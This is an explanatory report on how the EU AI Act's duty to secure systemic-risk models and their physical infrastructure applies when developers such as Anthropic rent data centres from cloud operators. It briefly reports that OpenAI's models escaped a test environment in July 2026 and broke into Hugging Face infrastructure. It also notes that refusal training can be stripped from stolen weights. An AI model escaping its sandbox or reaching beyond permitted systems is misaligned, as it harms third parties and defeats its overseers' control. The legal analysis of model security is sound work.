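# Securing rented AI infrastructure under the EU AI Act: the duties of systemic-risk model providers

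## The duty, the models and who owns the machines

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to protect those models against theft and attack, and to protect "the physical infrastructure of the model". OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of that infrastructure. They rent most of it from American cloud companies, which own the chips and in some cases also sell access to the model to their own customers. The developers are therefore legally responsible for protecting data centres that other companies control.

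### Models, weights and theft

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their own products. Developers train such a model by using thousands of specialised chips to process a huge body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough. These numbers are called the model weights, and there may be hundreds of billions of them. Using the trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. The weights have to be on the machines during both training and inference.

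The weights are a set of files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without most of the developer's controls. For instance, a developer can screen requests and answers or limit access to vetted customers, but these controls don't apply when a thief runs the model on other machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training changes the weights, a stolen copy will still refuse at first, but a thief can remove the refusals with a little more training.

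How much harm a stolen model could cause depends on what it can do. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four dangers that developers of the strongest models must always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company cannot recall a stolen model file the way it can take a product off the market.

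The AI Act has a separate class for the strongest models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is a hundred times the amount the Commission treats as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can place a model in the class even if it falls below the threshold.

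The duties fall on the model provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This includes companies based outside the EU, and it applies whether customers download the model, use it through a programming interface or get it as part of a cloud service. A cloud operator, meaning a company that owns or runs the machines, does not become a model provider just by renting them out. Some companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are both, because they develop models and also host other companies' models.

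### The wording of the duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The article does not define "adequate", list what the infrastructure includes, or exempt infrastructure that someone else owns.

Some of the missing detail is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves. In the European Commission's online text, *Recital 115* calls for protection of "the model and its physical infrastructure, if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". Article 55 does not contain the words "if appropriate", and it is unclear how much they narrow the duty. "Entire model lifecycle" is clearer and means that the duty covers training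 as well as the period when customers use the model. The threats in the recital include accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft. The measures it suggests include securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" and "cyber and physical access controls". A company that rents its servers can secure the weights and algorithms largely by itself, but it needs the owner's help to secure the servers and control access to the building.

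The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces it. For models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give a later deadline of 2 August 2027. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, a different part of the law, but lawyers at Wilson Sonsini confirm in WSGR Data Advisor that it did not change the August 2026 enforcement date.

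### The Code and its Security Goal

Because "adequate" is vague, model providers look for its meaning in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") covers only systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, although Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence. Other companies have to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several signatories are also large cloud operators, but their commitments apply to their own models, and the Code places no separate commitments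 on a company for hosting another company's models.

In Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for "their models and their physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle", to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. This wording omits the earlier qualifier "if appropriate".

Each signatory must then write a Security Goal stating which attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not act for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of what the company's models can do now and what they will probably be able to do later. The measure does not name foreign intelligence services, so the goal has to cover them only if the company expects them. Two companies with similar models could therefore set different goals. Their discretion is limited, however,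 because each signatory must describe its Security Goal to the AI Office, list its security measures and explain how the measures meet the goal.

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the measures under five headings: general security mitigations, protection of unreleased model parameters (the Code's term for weights), hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters, insider threats, and security assurance. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase in the measures as a model grows more capable.

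A model is exempt from Commitment 6 of the Code if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing over the free alternative. Article 55 has no such exemption. As stronger open models are released, more closed models become exempt. For models that are not exempt, the commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company that rents servers has not met the deletion condition if a copy remains on one of them.

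### How much of the hardware is rented

As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use computing capacity rented from cloud companies, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their computing power.

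Anthropic is the tenant whose finances are known in the most detail, because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Six months earlier, such leases were worth roughly $50.2 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, more than eighteen times what it spent on property and equipment.

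Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while the headline of Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub notes that the measures in the filing overlap, so they can't simply be added together. How Anthropic uses its computing power matters more for security. Downing reports that most of the $8.9 billion spent on computing went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore develops its models on the machines it rents, and a break-in there could reach an unreleased model.

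The clearest contrast is Google, which Epoch AI estimates owns the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Most of that capacity comes from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind presumably works mainly on its parent company's machines. The contrast is still one of degree, because Google rents a large share of its capacity to other firms and by 2026 was also renting from others. Epoch AI lists both Google and Anthropic among the companies that rent from SpaceX.

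### Three hosting cases

"Rented" infrastructure covers several arrangements. Three are common in the industry, and each divides the building, the chips and the software differently among the parties. Anthropic uses all three, so it is a convenient example. The details below are from 2026, and such deals change within months.

In a rented cluster, the model provider runs its own software on a cloud operator's machines. Anthropic's largest such arrangement is probably with Amazon, which it calls its primary cloud provider and training partner in a company announcement. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) puts the deal at more than $100 billion over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude.

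The better documented example is SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI and now rents out part of its computing capacity. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company agreed in May 2026 to give Anthropic access to capacity at two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That comes to about $45 billion. Forlini reports that, after further deals, the two companies had agreed by October on up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips and the data centres, which straddle Tennessee and Mississippi, according to *SpaceX IPO Reveals Anthropic’s $15 Billion Annual Compute Deal*. Anthropic owns the models and the scheduling software it uses to distribute work among its suppliers' chips.

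Two features of the May agreements affect security. First, either side can end them with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may have to move its weights elsewhere and clear the old machines within three months. Second, SpaceX, which rents the machines to Anthropic, is also a direct competitor and trains its own model, Grok 5, at the same site, Colossus II. Anthropic's bigger suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it too, and it has warned investors that they may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs.

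A cloud-run model service reverses the roles, because the cloud operator holds a copy of the weights and serves the model to its own customers. Anthropic says it sells Claude this way on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, and OpenAI's models are also available through cloud partners. On Bedrock, a customer sends a request to Amazon, which runs Anthropic's model in its own data centre and returns the answer. Amazon sells Bedrock from data centres in several parts of the world, so the copy of Claude that answers a European customer may be inside or outside the EU.

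It is uncertain how much control the model provider keeps in this case. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI notes that the developer may have so little operational control over the machines that it cannot switch them to its own research. Who pays for the machines is a poor guide to who controls them. Anthropic pays for the computing power behind these services and counts all the revenue as its own, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the machines and counted only 20% of the revenue. Under both arrangements, the serving machines must hold a copy of the weights. Whether the cloud operator's staff could read that copy depends on the contract and the technical set-up, and the accounts show neither.

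The last case is the leased site, a data centre built or reserved for one model provider but owned and partly staffed by other companies. In Anthropic's programme, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips inside and runs its models on them. The first such site opened in 2026, and Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of data centre development and operations. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, will own a group of further sites in the United States. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that Anthropic will pay only the rent.

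Forlini describes Anthropic Direct as "essentially standing up its own data centers", and it does bring the model provider closer to the hardware than a shared cloud would. Anthropic has the site to itself, so no rival trains models there. But it does not deal with fewer outsiders, because the landlord, the firm that leases out the chips and the firm that operates the building can be three separate companies. Article 55 binds none of them in those roles. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and data centre agreements last twenty. The terms on guards, locks and access that Anthropic accepts for a building today may therefore still be in force after three or four generations of chips and many models.

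## What "the physical infrastructure of the model" covers when it is rented

"The physical infrastructure of the model" probably covers the machines a model provider rents, in any country, as well as those it owns. If it covered only what the provider owns, Article 55 would make nobody responsible for securing rented data centres, and the phrase would cover very little for OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither a court nor the European Commission has settled the point, and parts of the argument for including rented machines are weaker than they first look.

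### Three wordings and a definition

The AI Act refers to "the physical infrastructure of the model". A model is a set of files and cannot own property, so the phrase has to mean the machines used to store or run it. Drafters who wanted to cover only the company's own property could have written "the provider's infrastructure".

The equivalent phrase in Recital 115 is "its physical infrastructure", but it is qualified by "if appropriate". The qualifier sits between commas and could limit either the infrastructure or the words that follow, "along the entire model lifecycle". It has an obvious use when a company publishes a model's weights, because strangers then run copies on machines all over the world, and it would be pointless to make the company guard them. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* confirms that systemic-risk models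 released this way are not exempt from Article 55, so the drafters had good reason to include a qualifier. A tenant might argue for a less obvious reading, that it is never appropriate to make one company protect another company's building, but a recital cannot override the article it explains.

The Code is the hardest of the three to interpret. Signatories promise to protect "their models and their physical infrastructure", and the second "their" could refer to the models or to the signatories. If it refers to the signatories, this is the only wording in the three that suggests ownership. But the measures that Samwald and colleagues attach to the promise suggest that rented infrastructure is covered too. Signatories must keep a secure register of "all devices and locations" where they store weights, and must restrict physical access to data centres, with no exception for rented ones. The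 Code also requires every commitment to be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This supports including rented servers, because a thief gets the same file from a rented server as from an owned one.

A workable definition of the model's physical infrastructure is the machines, storage, network equipment and rooms that hold a copy of the weights or offer a way to reach one, whoever owns them. The definition applies from the start of the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place at the large pre-training run. This is the main run on a large amount of data that gives the model its general abilities, and smaller experimental runs before it do not count. Any later development by the provider, or by someone working on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not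 create a new model. Half-trained copies therefore count as copies of the model, since they are made after the lifecycle has begun.

This definition is an inference from the texts. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and they do not say who must secure a data centre that belongs to a third party. They mention third-party hosting only in answer to other questions. For example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider, and offering a model through a cloud service is one way of placing it on the market. The closest they come to an answer is a paragraph on incident reports, under which the AI Office expects model providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches of "the model or its physical infrastructure", with no exception for rented infrastructure. A break-in at a rented data centre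 could therefore oblige the provider to file a report, which it can do only if the data centre's owner tells it about the break-in.

Legal commentators have given the question little attention. The overview of these duties and their enforcement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes guides to the Act, does not discuss third-party hosting. The law firm Freshfields lists cloud services and customers' own infrastructure among the routes by which a model can reach the market, which is a separate issue from securing rented infrastructure. The first scholarly commentary devoted to the general-purpose AI provisions appeared in April 2026, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites its chapter on Article 55, by Bastians and Nicolai. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), general editor Christoph Winter warned that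 many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

### Does the duty follow the model onto rented machines?

The case for a duty that follows the model wherever it goes has four premises:

1. The duty attaches to placing a model on the EU market, wherever the model provider is based.
2. Article 55 names no owner and no place.
3. Recital 115 lists servers and physical access controls among the protections.
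4. On any other reading, a model provider could escape the duty by renting.

The rule about the EU market is well established and applies to some companies that never sell in Europe directly. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the European Commission treats the model as placed on that market and the developer as its provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU. The Future of Life Institute finds a similar reading convincing but adds that it has not yet been confirmed in practice.

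The duty sets a condition for selling a model in the EU, and the condition concerns how the seller looks after the model. It can therefore cover a data centre in Tennessee used by a Californian company that sells the model in France, even though the EU has no general authority over buildings in Tennessee. Other duties in the same chapter of the Act already work this way. A company must count the computation it used for training, and document the training, even if all of it took place in the United States. The Commission also treats every version that descends from one pre-training run as the same model, so a copy that serves only American customers is still a copy of the model on sale in France, and anyone who steals it can use it against people in France. The duty does not cover a model that the company keeps out of the EU altogether.

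Article 55 does not mention who owns the infrastructure or where it is, but this omission proves less. It allows the wide reading without supporting it, since the drafters may have meant to include rented machines or may never have thought about them. It is also a stretch to call a cloud campus with thousands of customers the infrastructure "of" one model, but the definition above avoids this problem by covering only the parts of the campus that hold the weights or lead to them.

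Recital 115 gives more support, but in soft language. According to the European Commission's text, protection "could be facilitated by" securing servers and controlling access, in ways "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A tenant could argue that renting is one of those circumstances. It surely is, and it may well determine who installs the locks and who checks visitors, but it is much harder to see how it could remove the need for physical security. Someone who can walk up to a server and remove a drive is no less dangerous in a rented building, which usually has more outsiders in it.

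Article 55 requires providers to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. If rented infrastructure were not covered, a company that rented everything would still have to protect the model, so it would still need passwords, encryption and monitoring on the rented machines. It would escape only the physical duties, which are guards, locks and checks that nobody has tampered with the hardware. That would still be strange, because Google, which owns most of the machines it uses, would have a heavier duty than Anthropic for a similar model, even though Anthropic has more outsiders near its weights. Nothing in the text suggests that the drafters wanted this.

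### The objection from control

The most natural objection is that nobody can "ensure" what they do not control, and none of these replies answers it. Anthropic cannot dismiss a guard at a SpaceX data centre or search a SpaceX technician. If "ensure" requires the power to make something happen, the duty should extend only as far as that power.

A proposal that predates the Code gives the complaint some support. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, suggests that the law could require compute providers (the companies that supply the machines) to take physical and cybersecurity measures. American rules already do this for data centres that hold health or defence data. A legislature can therefore regulate data-centre security directly, but the EU did not do so in Article 55. One could conclude that the Article was never meant to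 cover the compute provider's data centre.

But a model provider does decide whether to put its weights in an operator's data centre. Before it uploads anything, it can compare operators, negotiate terms, ask for evidence and encrypt the files. Afterwards it can leave, as Anthropic can leave SpaceX's data centres on 90 days' notice. If no operator on offer is secure enough for a particular model, the duty in effect bans the provider from using any of them for that model. This is harsh, but it is possible to obey. The complaint would also excuse a company that owns its data centre but hires guards from a security firm and has no power to dismiss them, and nobody would say that hiring contractors ends the duty.

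The complaint is strongest when the model provider chose its operator carefully and something went wrong later. Suppose an operator with a good record secretly stops screening its staff, and one of them copies the weights. The provider was deceived, but it would be odd to say that Article 55 therefore no longer covers the building. The deception matters more to whether the protection was adequate and to how severely the Commission should respond.

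### What "ensure" and "adequate" demand

Lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make an effort. Article 55(1)(d) looks like a duty of result, but the result required is "an adequate level" of protection, not a guarantee that nobody ever steals the model. A theft is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the protection was too weak, and a provider with poor security is in breach even if no one has attacked it yet.

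The difference matters when a data centre operator refuses a model provider's request to inspect the site. Under a duty of effort, asking might be enough. Under Article 55, the provider must still reach an adequate level of protection, so it has to find another way or move the weights. The Code fits this reading. Samwald and colleagues use "best efforts" for gathering information to forecast future models, which is one part of monitoring a model after its release, but not for security. This is weak evidence, because the Code came after the Act and has different authors.

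What counts as "adequate" depends on the risk. The EU's Cybersecurity Act uses almost the same phrase for its certification schemes, which do not promise complete security. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission asks for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". The Code requires the risk to be acceptable, and according to its recitals, meeting that standard will often take at least the state of the art. Neither text allows a higher risk because of who owns the machines. The same rented cluster can therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for its successor, a problem that a tenant with a long lease is likely to face more than once.

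No binding standard lists the measures that count as "adequate". The Commission could once give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the 2026 amendment to the Act (the AI Omnibus, or Digital Omnibus) deleted that power, on the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect". The same paper reports that there is still no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that gives companies a legal presumption of compliance. The Code therefore binds only its signatories. The Commission suggests that other companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and it warns them to expect more requests for information.

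A model provider keeps its duty even when it delegates the work. In one of the Commission's examples, a company has another firm develop a model on its behalf, then places the model on the market itself. That company is the provider, although it developed nothing. If a company keeps the duty after outsourcing all of the development, it can hardly lose it by outsourcing the infrastructure. Scholars who allocate duties among companies also leave out the host. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann) divides them among foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A cloud operator that only supplies machines fits none of these roles. It could become a provider by altering the model substantially, and the Commission's rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the original training computation. Otherwise, a cloud operator's mistake may entitle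 the model provider to compensation under their contract, but it does not give the model provider a defence under Article 55.

### What the Code lets a tenant change

Measure 6.2 lets signatories replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. One reason Samwald and colleagues give for doing so is the signatory's "organisational context and digital infrastructure", and renting fits that description fairly well. The signatory must justify the replacement to the AI Office in its Model Report, the safety and security document it submits before a model goes on the market.

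How much this helps depends on the objective. For physical security, the objective is to prevent unauthorised physical access to systems that hold the weights. The measure is to admit only the staff who are needed and to inspect the site regularly for unauthorised people or devices. A tenant that is not allowed to inspect the site could rely on the owner's inspections and ask for the records, or it could rent a separate locked area and post its own guards. On a strict reading, encryption alone would not meet the objective, because it may make physical access useless to a thief but does not prevent it. A more generous reading would look to the purpose of keeping the weights from being stolen, and the Code's rule of interpretation leaves room for that. Even then, the company would have to explain why someone with tools and an hour alone with the server could do no harm.

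The phrase "as appropriate" gives further flexibility on encrypting stored weights, confidential computing (hardware meant to hide data from the machine's own operator), outside security reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws. It does not apply to the register of devices and locations, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, control of physical access, or intrusion detection, which calls for monitoring tools "on all networks and devices". On a rented cluster, some of those networks belong to the cloud operator. A tenant most needs flexibility on these unqualified measures because it cannot carry out several of them without the owner, and how the two share that work depends on their arrangement.

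Providers may phase in measures, but this helps less when they rent their infrastructure. The stages depend on the model's capabilities, so a provider can't postpone a measure just because the infrastructure's owner isn't ready.

### Backups, customers and power companies

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy months of work. Suppose a company keeps one in rented backup storage in a third country. The duty clearly covers that storage because the checkpoint is part of the model's lifecycle, and the register in the Code has to include it. If the company has encrypted the file well and keeps the key elsewhere, the duty still applies, but light physical security may be adequate because a thief would get only unreadable data. The checkpoint becomes a serious problem if the company forgets about it, because the Code's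 deletion condition then remains unmet.

A copy inside a customer's own data centre is a harder case. A bank or a government department may want to run a model on its own machines so that no request leaves the building. The European Commission lists copying a model "onto a customer's own infrastructure" as a way of placing it on the market, so the delivery can trigger the provider's duties. It would be strange if the same delivery also ended those duties for that copy. Yet the provider has less power here than anywhere else, because the customer owns the building and is paying for the model, so the provider cannot take its business to another supplier.

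If the words "if appropriate" relax the duty for any unpublished weights, they most plausibly do so here. The better view is still that the duty applies, because the provider chose to hand over the file. It can refuse customers with poor security, set conditions, or deliver the model on sealed hardware. It cannot reasonably disclaim responsibility for a copy while the weights are secret everywhere else.

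The duty very probably does not cover a power company outside the data centre's site. Electricity and cooling are physical infrastructure in the ordinary sense, and a data centre cannot run without them. But Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection, and a power cut stops the model without revealing it. Neither Recital 115 nor the Code's security commitment lists power cuts among the dangers.

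The cooling system is different when it offers a way to reach the weights, either because a technician must walk between the racks to service it or because its controller is on the same network as the servers. There is a reasonable policy case for also covering disruption of critical AI infrastructure, which *Governing Through the Cloud* treats as a public concern alongside theft. But Article 55 is poorly suited to that purpose, since an attack that only turns the machines off gives nobody a copy of the model.

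### Models that are not yet on the market

Lawyers disagree most about models still in training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. If that is right, a rented training cluster stays outside the duty until the model launches. This would be a large gap, because most of Anthropic's computing spending goes to research and development.

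The European Commission, by contrast, maintains in its questions and answers that some duties apply during the development of models intended for the market, and it gives Article 55 as an example. Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that come from "the development" of a model. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which it may know before training has finished. That rule would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until launch.

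The Commission's argument is weaker for security than for risk assessment, because the word "development" appears in point (b), on risks, but not in point (d), on cybersecurity, and "lifecycle" appears only in the recitals. A model provider could therefore accept a duty to assess risks during training but deny any duty to secure the cluster. However, theft during training is itself a risk that comes from development, so point (b) already requires the provider to reduce it. A security duty that began at launch would also be too late if someone copied the weights during training, because no later measure could bring them back.

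*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an "open question" whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo distinguishes this question from the duties a company may have before releasing a model that the Act does cover. On Pistillo's reading, research and testing before any internal use arguably fall outside the Act, while internal use itself arguably falls inside it unless the model exists solely for scientific research and development. The Commission's guidelines partly answer the question by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might therefore already qualify.

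The dispute became less theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

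A company that plans to sell its model in the EU would be wise to treat the training cluster as covered from the first day of the large pre-training run, because the Commission takes that view and will decide whether to open a case. There may be a gap in coverage for a model that stays inside the company and supports no product, even though it could be the company's most capable model.

### Models weaker than an open one

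The Code's security exemption covers a model less capable than one that anybody can download, but Samwald and colleagues do not specify how to compare the two. Elsewhere in the Code, a company that wants lighter treatment because its model is as safe as an earlier one must show that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on any relevant test. The security exemption has no such requirement. For example, a closed model might be worse than the best open model at nearly everything but better at finding flaws in software. A thief would still gain something by stealing it, so the purpose of the exemption suggests that it should not apply, although a company could point to the model's lower average score and claim otherwise.

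The exemption is also broader than its apparent reason can justify, because it lifts the whole security commitment, including the measures against sabotage. A free alternative makes theft pointless, but an attacker who gets into the serving machines could still alter the weights so that the model gives harmful answers to the company's customers, and the availability of an open model would not reduce that harm.

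Article 55 still applies to an exempt model as long as the model is in the systemic-risk class. A signatory that relies on the exemption probably faces little enforcement risk in practice, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. But the signatory could still be in breach of Article 55, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The exemption also may not reduce a tenant's security work much, because it covers the model rather than the data centre, and the cluster that serves an exempt model may also hold checkpoints of that model's successor.

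## Dividing the security work between model provider and cloud operator

Article 55 makes a model provider responsible for the security of the machines it rents from a cloud operator, but the provider can do only part of the work itself. The operator does the rest, under a division of tasks that cloud companies designed for all their customers, not specifically to protect model weights. That division fits some of the Code's security measures well but others badly, especially when the operator also runs the model.

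### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

Cloud companies call this division shared responsibility. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS secures the buildings, hardware, networks and software behind its services, which it calls security "of" the cloud. The customer secures whatever it puts in the cloud, which AWS calls security "in" the cloud.

On a rented machine, the cloud operator and the tenant each secure part of the software. Cloud companies use a software layer called virtualisation to divide a physical computer into several virtual ones, each of which looks to its tenant like a complete machine. AWS is responsible for that layer and everything beneath it, including the physical security of the data centre. The tenant updates the operating system on its virtual machine, secures its own programs and sets the firewall. A model provider that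 trains on rented AWS machines therefore controls the software that reads the weights, but that software runs on a virtualisation layer and hardware that AWS controls.

The cloud operator takes on more of the security work when the customer buys a more fully managed service. With Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the storage software. The customer has only to manage its data, choose among encryption options and decide who gets access.

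AWS sorts individual security measures in the same way. Both sides carry out some of them, each on its own layer, so AWS patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating system. The customer "fully inherits" physical measures, which means it can count AWS's guards and locks towards its own security. This is a sensible saving for a shop that keeps its order records in the cloud, but it is riskier for a model provider, because the model file on the server may be the most valuable thing the company has and Article 55 contains no rule on inheriting protection from somebody else.

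### Doing the work and answering for it

AWS uses "responsibility" to mean who performs a task, but a model provider keeps its Article 55 duty even when another company does the work. If an AWS technician propped open a door and an intruder stole a drive containing Claude's weights, securing the door would have been AWS's task under its shared responsibility model, but the European Commission would still question Anthropic.

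The Code's rules on allocating responsibility, in Commitment 8, apply inside the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four kinds of responsibility that a signatory must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the work is adequate. Samwald and colleagues divide these among the signatory's own board, executives and teams. The only outsiders they list are those who give assurance, such as auditors, so a cloud operator has no place in the scheme. The scheme is still of some use to a provider that rents infrastructure, because the easiest way to satisfy the commitment is to make a senior executive the owner of each risk. That executive is then responsible for the risk of theft from a rented data centre, even if another company employs the guards.

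A signatory also has to vouch in its Model Report for the security measures it inherits from the cloud operator, even though it may know about them mainly from the operator's own documents.

### Who can carry out each measure

Most of the Code's infrastructure measures protect "unreleased" weights. The word is best read as "unpublished", since the security commitment continues after a model goes on sale.

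The table below shows who can carry out each measure in practice. The entries for the rented cluster use AWS's division of tasks. The entries for the leased site are based on who owns and runs each layer, but a particular lease may divide the work differently.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | Rented cluster | Cloud-run model service | Leased site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of every device and location that stores weights | Model provider for the copies it makes; only the cloud operator knows which drives hold them | Cloud operator | Model provider, if it runs the storage |
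| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Model provider inside its virtual machines; cloud operator beneath them | Cloud operator | Model provider |
| Encryption and key storage | Model provider, using hardware that the cloud operator supplies | Cloud operator, once it has the weights | Model provider, on leased hardware |
| Decryption only to non-persistent memory | Model provider's software, if the cloud operator's software leaves the memory alone | Cloud operator | Model provider |
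| Physical access limits and site inspections | Cloud operator | Cloud operator | Landlord or site operator; model provider too, if the lease allows |
| Staff background checks | Each company for its own staff | Cloud operator for nearly everyone near the weights | Each of several companies for its own staff |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Model provider on its own systems; the rest needs the cloud operator's permission | Cloud operator | Model provider on the servers; the building needs the owner's permission |
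| Intrusion detection | Split at the virtualisation layer | Cloud operator | Model provider on the servers; site operator on doors, cameras and cooling |

Encryption is the tenant's best tool in a rented cluster. The Code calls for at least 256-bit security, with the keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component designed to resist attempts to extract them. The tenant can choose the keys and decide which of its programs may use them, but it relies on the cloud operator's hardware to protect them because the TPM is part of the rented machine.

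AWS offers its own version, NitroTPM. Since September 2025, tenants have been able to use it to check that a rented machine, including one with AI chips, is running the software they expect (AWS, 2025). Before then, a tenant could lock its own administrators out of a machine but couldn't verify that the machine was set up that way. The check is a real gain for tenants, although an AWS component still produces the result. The Code's measure on confidential computing is meant to address the same weakness.

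Decrypting weights only in non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, is meant to keep readable copies off disks. A model provider can write its own software to follow this rule. Only the cloud operator can prevent software beneath the virtual machine from breaking it, for instance by saving the contents of memory to disk after a crash so that engineers can find the fault.

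The wording on background checks leaves it unclear whether they cover a cloud operator's staff. Samwald and colleagues call for checks on "employees and contractors" who have access to the weights, might reasonably obtain it, or can reach the systems that control access. A cloud technician with high-level access seems to fit this description. But the stated objective is to stop insiders who try to gain "work-related access with the Signatory", which sounds like people who work for the model provider. On that reading, the measure does not cover the cloud operator's employees.

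The wider reading makes more sense because the Security Goal has to cover insiders, and a technician who can open the server is an insider, whoever employs them. A model provider that accepts this reading still cannot run the checks, because it does not know who the technicians are and privacy law may stop their employer from sharing the results. In practice, it can ask what kind of screening the cloud operator does and decide whether that is enough.

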